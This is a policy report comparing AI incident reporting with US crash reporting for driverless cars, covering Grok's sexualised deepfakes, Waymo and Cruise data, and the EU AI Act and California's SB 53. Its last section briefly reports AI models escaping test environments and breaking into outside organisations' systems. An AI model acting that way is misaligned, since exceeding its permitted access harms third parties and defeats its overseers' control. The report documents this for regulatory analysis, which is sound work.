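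Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding, because 23,338 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it includes images of children in swimwear that may not meet the legal definition. Because it includes such images, the estimate is compatible with Musk's statement on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. X was slow to remove even the images the centre had identified. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January.

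Two other groups made their own estimates. Conger and colleagues had AI models sort 525,000 images and checked some by hand. They counted only images of women and cautiously estimated at least 1.8 million over nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers an earlier period, mostly before the peak.

| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Result |
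|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December – 8 January | 65% sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | at least 41% sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | more than 20,000 | 25 December – 1 January | 53% with people in minimal clothing |

AI Forensics also found that 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger. That figure includes fully dressed children, so it does not conflict with the centre's 0.5%.

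Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, while Bloomberg gave her count as 6,700 an hour. The hourly figure is more plausible, since 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour.

The best evidence on consent comes from a much smaller sample of about 500 posts, collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. The Guardian reported that nearly three quarters of them asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The posts show that users often targeted real people, but that share can't be applied to the 3 million images, because the posts were requests and may not have been typical.

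### Direct harm to people outside the conversation

Here the system's output is itself the injury, so a woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself made by Grok on X does not have to rule out an earlier illness as the cause. Some users would have gone to another "nudifying" tool if Grok had refused, so some of these images would have been made anyway. But the scale suggests that Grok drew in many people who had not made such images before. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than images, so the comparison is rough.

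Terms of use are also a much weaker defence here. OpenAI could argue that Adam Raine had broken the rules he accepted when he used ChatGPT. The people in Grok's images had not asked Grok for anything. Some had accepted X's terms when they opened accounts, but posting a selfie is not consent to a sexualised version of it. Others were not involved at all. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge.

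The number of Grok users is a poor measure of how many people were at risk. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025, but anyone with a photograph online could be harmed.

xAI's strongest defence is that the wrongdoer is the person who asks for the image. Musk said early on that users who made illegal content would face consequences, and police have since arrested several. According to Masnick and Bode, some of the arrests followed reports from X itself, and in July xAI sued a user over such material while facing lawsuits of its own. The user's guilt does not clear the company, though. Grok made each image and published it from an account that xAI controlled, and X was able to stop most of the public images within two weeks once it decided to.

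### Rival tools and missing tests

Developers had known about this danger for years. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 47 million views. Microsoft changed its Designer image generator in response to prevent further abuse. When OpenAI launched a new image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025, it announced tighter restrictions on pictures of real people, especially nudity. Apple and Google ban nudifying apps from their stores and have removed some, but Engadget reported that they left Grok available.

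These safeguards were imperfect. Wired reported in December 2025 that users had made bikini pictures of real women with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. One lawsuit alleges that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", but nobody had published a comparison of how often each company's tool refused such requests. The clearest difference was that Grok combined an editing tool with a mass audience, so a user could make an image and humiliate its subject in one step.

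There is no public record of an outside test of Grok's editing feature before its release, and neither British nor EU law required one. Both required X to assess its own risks. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the dangers their services create. X had produced three annual risk reports under this law, and according to Vergnolle, none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

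Outsiders tested Grok only after the harm had begun. AI Forensics published its analysis on 5 January, and Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, dated its risk assessment 22 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, planned tests for February and March using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

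### Eleven months of investigations

Regulators in many countries reacted within days, but neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has yet ruled on the images.

| Authority | Action | State in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Investigation under the Online Safety Act, opened 12 January | Deciding whether X broke the law | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
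| European Commission | Investigation under the Digital Services Act, opened in January | Open | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California attorney general | Investigation under state law, opened 14 January | No reported outcome | Depends on the violation |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Investigation under privacy law | Found a violation in June | None, as the office cannot impose fines |

Kendall had asked Ofcom for an update in "days not weeks". Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether X properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether it protected users from them. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling, after X had tightened its age checks on pornography. Before Ofcom can conclude that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company reply. This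 procedure protects companies from unfair penalties, but it takes far longer than an image takes to spread.

Britain's Online Safety Act also leaves out some chatbots. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post. A chatbot falls outside the act if it talks only to its own user, does not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom has said the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. Ofcom therefore has more power over Grok's public posts than over images that users make in private.

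The EU has since added a ban to its AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When legislators agreed on the ban in May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reported that it covers not only purpose-built nudifying apps but any system sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images.

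Grok's edits often put adults in bikinis, and some of those images may show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity, so the EU ban could miss much of what the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted. Enforcement has also barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect.

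In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps victims who find the images, but the Act does not require developers to test image tools before releasing them. Private lawsuits may put more pressure on xAI, and Baltimore has also sued under consumer-protection law.

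The governments that acted fastest blocked Grok outright. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines that same week. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access within two weeks, after the company added safeguards or promised changes. X was under pressure from many countries at once, so it is unclear how much the blocks contributed to this response. The blocks also cut off people who used Grok for harmless purposes.

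### Was a test missing, or a duty to act?

A small common test would have caught this failure because Grok's fault was not rare. Even if Grok had complied with only one in ten requests for sexualised edits, a tester who sent 50 would have had a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. Tests involving children are legally difficult because a tester who gets the system to produce an illegal image may commit a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed an exemption for authorised testers. But testers could have exposed the main weakness using only photographs of adult volunteers.

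However, xAI hardly needed a test to learn that Grok would undress women in public replies on X. The news site 404 Media had reported this in May 2025, seven months before the one-click feature. Musk then drew attention to the trend himself. A poor test result with no consequences would have added little to what the company already knew, whereas a binding pass mark could have delayed the release. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. For the release itself, the evidence favours enforcement, because X already had a duty to assess its risks and regulators did not make it include Grok in time.

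A common test would be more useful for checking whether X has fixed Grok. X says it has restricted Grok, and journalists and child-protection groups say it still fails, but they have all used different methods. Outsiders cannot tell whether Grok now complies with half of requests for sexual images of people who haven't consented or one in 200, or whether Gemini does better. Even the refusal index that Artificial Analysis launched in December leaves out such images. A fair test would also have to include legitimate requests, such as a clothing shop asking for swimwear pictures.

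The new EU ban makes such a measure more urgent. Providers must have "adequate technical safeguards", according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). A regulator cannot apply that phrase consistently without deciding how often a safeguard may fail. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, as *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026) reports.

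## Driverless cars in the United States: crash reports on a common form

Outsiders know much more about the safety of driverless cars than about the safety of image tools such as Grok. Since 2021, companies that build or operate driverless cars in the United States have had to report crashes on a common form to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Researchers can use the crash reports and the mileage to calculate Waymo's crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

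### What companies must report

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which names dozens of vehicle makers, software suppliers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control the speed while a human watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, even if the software handed control to a human just before impact.

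| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

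The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not confirmed the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

This version took effect in June 2025 and reduced what companies must report. Operators of driverless cars previously had to report any physical contact, and one report concerned a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The new threshold removes many trivial reports, so a drop in reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer. For driver assistance, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of crashes in which the only serious result was a towed vehicle. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department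 keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the government should have been strengthening the programme. In 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting requirements for another three years.

### From a crash count to a crash rate

Companies do not have to report how many cars they operate or how far the cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may have more crashes than a rival simply because it has more vehicles covering many more miles.

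Waymo's voluntary mileage figures fill this gap for one company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used them to compare Waymo with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. All three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers.

The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all companies. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then removed those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash, which left 736. Because the figures for human drivers include only crashes that the police recorded, they read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles.

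Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222 billion miles = 4.06 crashes per million miles

Both counts include every vehicle involved, whoever was at fault. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64. For crashes that injured someone, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, with an interval from 68% to 89%.

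Waymo's driverless cars had 16 of these crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but they drove more than four times as far in 2024, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. With so few crashes in 2023, the fall may be due to chance, but the higher count is no evidence that the cars became more dangerous. Nobody can convert the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database to rates in this way.

No one can make it for Waymo's competitors either. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had 38 such crashes in 2023, more than twice Waymo's number. Without comparable mileage, Teoh and colleagues could not tell whether Cruise's cars drove worse or just drove more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash companies have, which lets it include every company that files reports, but this method cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

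Even 50 million miles is too few to compare Waymo with human drivers on the rarest and worst outcomes. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's cars were involved in three crashes with cyclists, and human drivers would be expected to have two or three.

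### How fair is the comparison with human drivers?

The figures for human drivers come from police records in California, Arizona and Texas and federal mileage estimates. Teoh and colleagues used only the urban areas where Waymo operated, and left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. The result still depends heavily on which Waymo crashes they counted.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
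|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Certainly or possibly reportable to police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Certainly reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is an unfair comparison because human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. But the choice between the other two rows depends on the judgement of three researchers who had only short and often incomplete descriptions.

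The researchers believe they erred toward counting too many crashes as reportable, because the police were involved in only 68% of those they had marked as certainly reportable. However, the police were involved in 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those the researchers had excluded. If these shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, or about 1.7 per million miles. That rate is still 59% below the human rate, so the main finding would still hold.

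The mileage figures are in principle less reliable, because Waymo supplies them. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. IIHS found almost the same reduction, but its underlying rates are very different. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over five times the IIHS figure of 1.27.

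Waymo raises the human rate to allow for injuries not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. Both adjustments are defensible, but Waymo is choosing the benchmark for its own product and has an obvious interest in a high one. As a rough check, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study, even though Waymo's figure includes injuries that never reached a police record.

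People also disagree about which human drivers to compare driverless cars with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe". Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Drivers of newer cars are easier to separate out as a group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for people driving latest-generation vehicles. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

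Some of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people in the cars to hurt, not from better driving. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the Waymo car was empty.

The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars crashed less often than the average human driver on the city streets where they operated. The size of the advantage is less certain, and it varied by city. The overall crash rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix.

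### What happened when Cruise left out a fact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA as the order required, but its written reports left out the dragging. Its staff also met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging, which it had learned about from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that staff had planned to rely on the video instead of explaining what it showed, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials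 from seeing it properly.

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country within days, and in November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and that November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

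The fines were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise, and they came about a year after the crash. The suspension came 22 days after the crash and took the cars off the road. The reporting requirement worked largely because the DMV could withdraw a permit when it no longer trusted the company. Most chatbot developers have no such permit. It also helped that more than one agency was asking about the crash and that the car had recorded it on video.

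A company can also lawfully keep details from the public by asking NHTSA to treat three parts of a report as confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Teoh and colleagues found that almost every description they read was at least partly blacked out, and some entirely. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, ran into the same problem with federal records of deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. NHTSA may see the full text, but outside researchers cannot check the agency's conclusions.

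### Dangerous driving without a crash

Waymo has had to correct several serious faults despite its low crash rate. In December 2025 it issued a recall, which for software usually means an update, because its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo reported no collisions. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the corrected software was fully deployed.

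Two weeks later, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Days earlier, California's DMV had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the DMV's reasons: three cars had driven into construction zones, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions or injuries. The IIHS study excluded freeways, so its findings do not cover this fault.

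In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told driverless car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance could cause a patient's death without hitting anything. If the blockage does not contribute to a crash, the company does not have to report it under the order, and it does not appear in crash rates. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents if it learns of them another way, as it did with the school buses.

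The cars did not have to pass a federal test for these faults before they carried passengers. The United States does not approve vehicles before sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well a car drives itself. Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether its software is ready. California requires permits, but the DMV imposed its freeway ban only after cars had entered the construction zones.

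The driverless car industry reports crashes on a common form but has no common external standard for driving, though this may change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule that would begin by asking the public how to assess the cars' performance and eventually lead to tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

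### What would work for chatbots

A robotaxi company nearly always knows about a crash because it owns its cars and their sensors record almost every impact. A chatbot company has a record of the conversation but rarely learns what happened afterwards. If a chatbot tells a man with severe asthma to see a doctor within two days and he dies that night, the company sees only that he stopped writing, and his family may not know that he had asked the chatbot for advice.

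Privately owned cars with driver assistance are a closer parallel to chatbots. NHTSA says that their makers may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. A maker whose cars send back detailed data may also report more crashes than a rival because it detects more of them. Similarly, a chatbot company that searched for harm to its users could look more dangerous than one that did not. A regulator would have to require the same search from every company, or test the chatbots itself.

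California and the European Union now require frontier developers to report some serious incidents. A chatbot regulator could easily copy NHTSA's rule about unconfirmed allegations by requiring developers to report, within five days, any complaint or lawsuit alleging that a chatbot's reply led to a death or to hospital treatment. The regulator would then learn of complaints that never reach a court or a newspaper. It would still miss most cases of bad advice, since few people would know to complain, and it would have to investigate an allegation before treating it as a harm.

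Exposure figures should be easier to obtain for chatbots than for cars, because developers already count their users and conversations. OpenAI has published how many people ask ChatGPT about health each week. But chatbots have no baseline equivalent to human drivers. The police have recorded car crashes for decades, while nobody keeps a similar record of dangerous advice from relatives, search engines or telephone nurses. A regulator might learn that a chatbot missed one emergency in ten and still not know whether its users would have done better elsewhere. The regulator could still compare two chatbots if their developers reported in the same way.

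Grok's images suit crash-style reporting better than medical advice does. The harmful output is visible, and X has a record of what Grok posts there. X could therefore report how many images Grok had made in total and how many were sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Somebody outside the company would need to define which images count and check a sample, just as the IIHS researchers had to decide which bumps were crashes. Consent would be harder to establish than damage to a car, but a regulator could at least count complaints from the people shown.

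## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: which harms the laws reach

Two laws now require frontier developers to report some incidents, much as NHTSA requires robotaxi companies to report crashes. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators wrote SB 53 and the strictest EU duties mainly to address catastrophes, so both are poorly suited to harms such as a chatbot giving one patient bad advice.

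| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Mainly a summary of the training data |
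| Deadline for a first incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Required by the code of practice, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million in the EU. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than half an hour of that revenue.

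### What counts as a catastrophe in California

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to pass two tests. The first is scale: a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The other concerns what the model does. It must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
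- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include any harm from such a catastrophe. They also include loss of control over a model, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if either kills or injures even one person. The last kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

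The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined figures. Outsiders will not be able to look up how many incidents OpenAI reported to California, although they can look up how many crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA.

SB 53 does not require developers to have their models tested by outsiders. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved with each new model. A company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, which would have given the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement. *California's AI Safety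 Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the final law as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its published safety framework, and it must publish its reasons within 30 days if it materially changes the framework. Google DeepMind previously dropped a numerical threshold without clear justification. It would now have to justify any material change.

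But SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover without saying how well it must cover them. A company could satisfy it with a framework like Cohere's, which scored 8% in the SaferAI comparison. A company also takes on more legal risk by making detailed promises than by making vague ones. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, so the Midas Project could not take the dispute to court itself.

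New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a third in Illinois as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

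### What the EU requires

The AI Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a stricter set for those with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every developer must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and hand it to regulators on request. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties.

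The developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Article 55, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 55 AI Act*, requires the evaluation to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not name those protocols or set a pass mark, so the requirement falls short of a common external standard. The Act lets the Commission set measurement methods to make documentation comparable, but that clause mainly concerns computing power and energy use.

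Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in August 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply, or persuade the Commission that another way of complying is adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the code, both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test a model for systemic risk. A developer can skip the outside test only if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early, for example with a public call, and could not find a qualified evaluator. After a failed search, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

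The exception for similar models is reasonable for minor updates, since repeating every test would take evaluators away from riskier models. But the developer initially decides whether a model is similar enough to qualify. Each developer also sets the level of risk it will accept, so even models tested by outsiders need not meet the same standard.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the result, as NHTSA's do:

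| What the model contributed to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that developers must update the report every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in news reports and research, and give users a way to report them. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to do so.

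### Would a fatal medical error trigger a duty?

Suppose the man with severe asthma dies after ChatGPT tells him he can wait two days to see a doctor. Whether SB 53 requires OpenAI to report his death depends on four questions.

1. **Is it a frontier model?** OpenAI is a large frontier developer, but the duty applies to incidents involving its frontier models. A small model such as gpt-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health was using at the time of the Mount Sinai tests, may fall below the threshold. OpenAI does not publish the figure that would settle it.
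2. **Was the harm large enough to be a catastrophe?** No, because one man died and the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.
3. **Did the model do one of the listed things?** No. It gave bad advice, and did not help with a weapon, commit one of the listed crimes or evade anyone's control.
4. **Did the death result from a loss of control?** SB 53 does not define the term, but a wrong answer to an ordinary question hardly fits it.

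OpenAI would not have to report the death. The third answer matters more than the second because it would be the same if the advice had killed 5,000 people. Even if the third answer were different, the law counts deaths from a "single incident", and conversations with different patients would probably be separate incidents. The hypothetical medicines chatbot could therefore injure 3,000 people a week without ever reaching the threshold.

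In the EU, the death might have to be reported. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death, so one patient's death is enough. The EU code would then give OpenAI ten days to report it, starting when the company learned of the model's involvement. But OpenAI would probably never hear of the death. Even if it did, the code requires a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved, which gives the developer more room than NHTSA's rule does to dismiss an allegation as too weak.

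*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the related problem that companies may disagree on when an incident counts as serious. Their incident totals would then be hard to compare.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to test for this failure before release. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes harm to public health that can spread "at scale". But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker chatbots also give bad medical advice. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Medical error is not one of them, and although a developer must also consider other risks to public health, it may conclude that they are not systemic.

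Another part of the Act comes closer by listing AI for emergency patient triage as high-risk, which brings duties on accuracy, human oversight and risk management. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

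Even then, the triage rule may not cover ChatGPT, because the category depends on the developer's intended purpose, and OpenAI says its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot might not have to meet the high-risk rules that would apply to a hospital's triage software, even if it gives the same advice to far more people.

### A suicide and a sexualised image

A death like Adam Raine's also falls outside SB 53. One death is below the law's threshold, and discouraging a teenager from seeking help is not among the acts it lists. Lawyers might argue that OpenAI had lost control of the model because it behaved against the company's guidelines, but then almost any harmful error would count as a loss of control. His parents could still send the state a report, as any member of the public may, but the office would not have to review it. California's companion chatbot law,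 SB 243, is much more relevant because it requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

If the same death happened in France, the EU's ten-day deadline could apply. The developer would also find it harder to claim ignorance than in the asthma case. OpenAI had the whole conversation, and according to the Raines' complaint, its own software had flagged hundreds of messages. A lawsuit describing those messages would give any company good reason to suspect a link between the chatbot and the death. A report to the regulator would not establish that the chatbot caused the death, but the regulator would learn of the case long before a trial.

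Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting a vulnerability such as their age. A family could invoke this ban against a companion app designed to keep lonely children talking. They would have to show that the app had materially distorted the child's behaviour, which is hard when the child already had other difficulties.

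SB 53 again imposes no duty to report Grok's sexualised images, because they did not kill 50 people and making them is not on the law's list. Several EU rules might apply, including the new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. The code's examples of risks to consider also include such images, and a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights counts as a serious incident. xAI signed the chapter that contains these commitments. But the systemic-risk duties may not cover Grok's image editor if it runs on a separate, smaller model. The Commission also could not yet enforce those duties in January 2026, at the height of the scandal.

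The EU's Digital Services Act, which already covers X, may address all three harms more directly, because it requires large platforms and search engines to assess risks to public health, minors and users' wellbeing. According to the American broadcaster KFGO, the Commission has said that ChatGPT should count as a large search engine under the same law. The duty to assess these risks would then depend on how many people use ChatGPT in Europe, not on how much computing power went into the model.

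SB 53's defenders can fairly reply that a law on catastrophes need not cover every injury. Emergency officials who received every complaint about a chatbot might miss the one that pointed to a biological weapon. States are also writing laws for other harms, and ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) describes bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. Separate laws make sense if each kind of harm is covered by one of them, but California has no equivalent of SB 243 for dangerous triage advice.

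### When AI agents attacked outside systems

Several incidents disclosed in summer 2026 were much closer to the kind both laws were written to address. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

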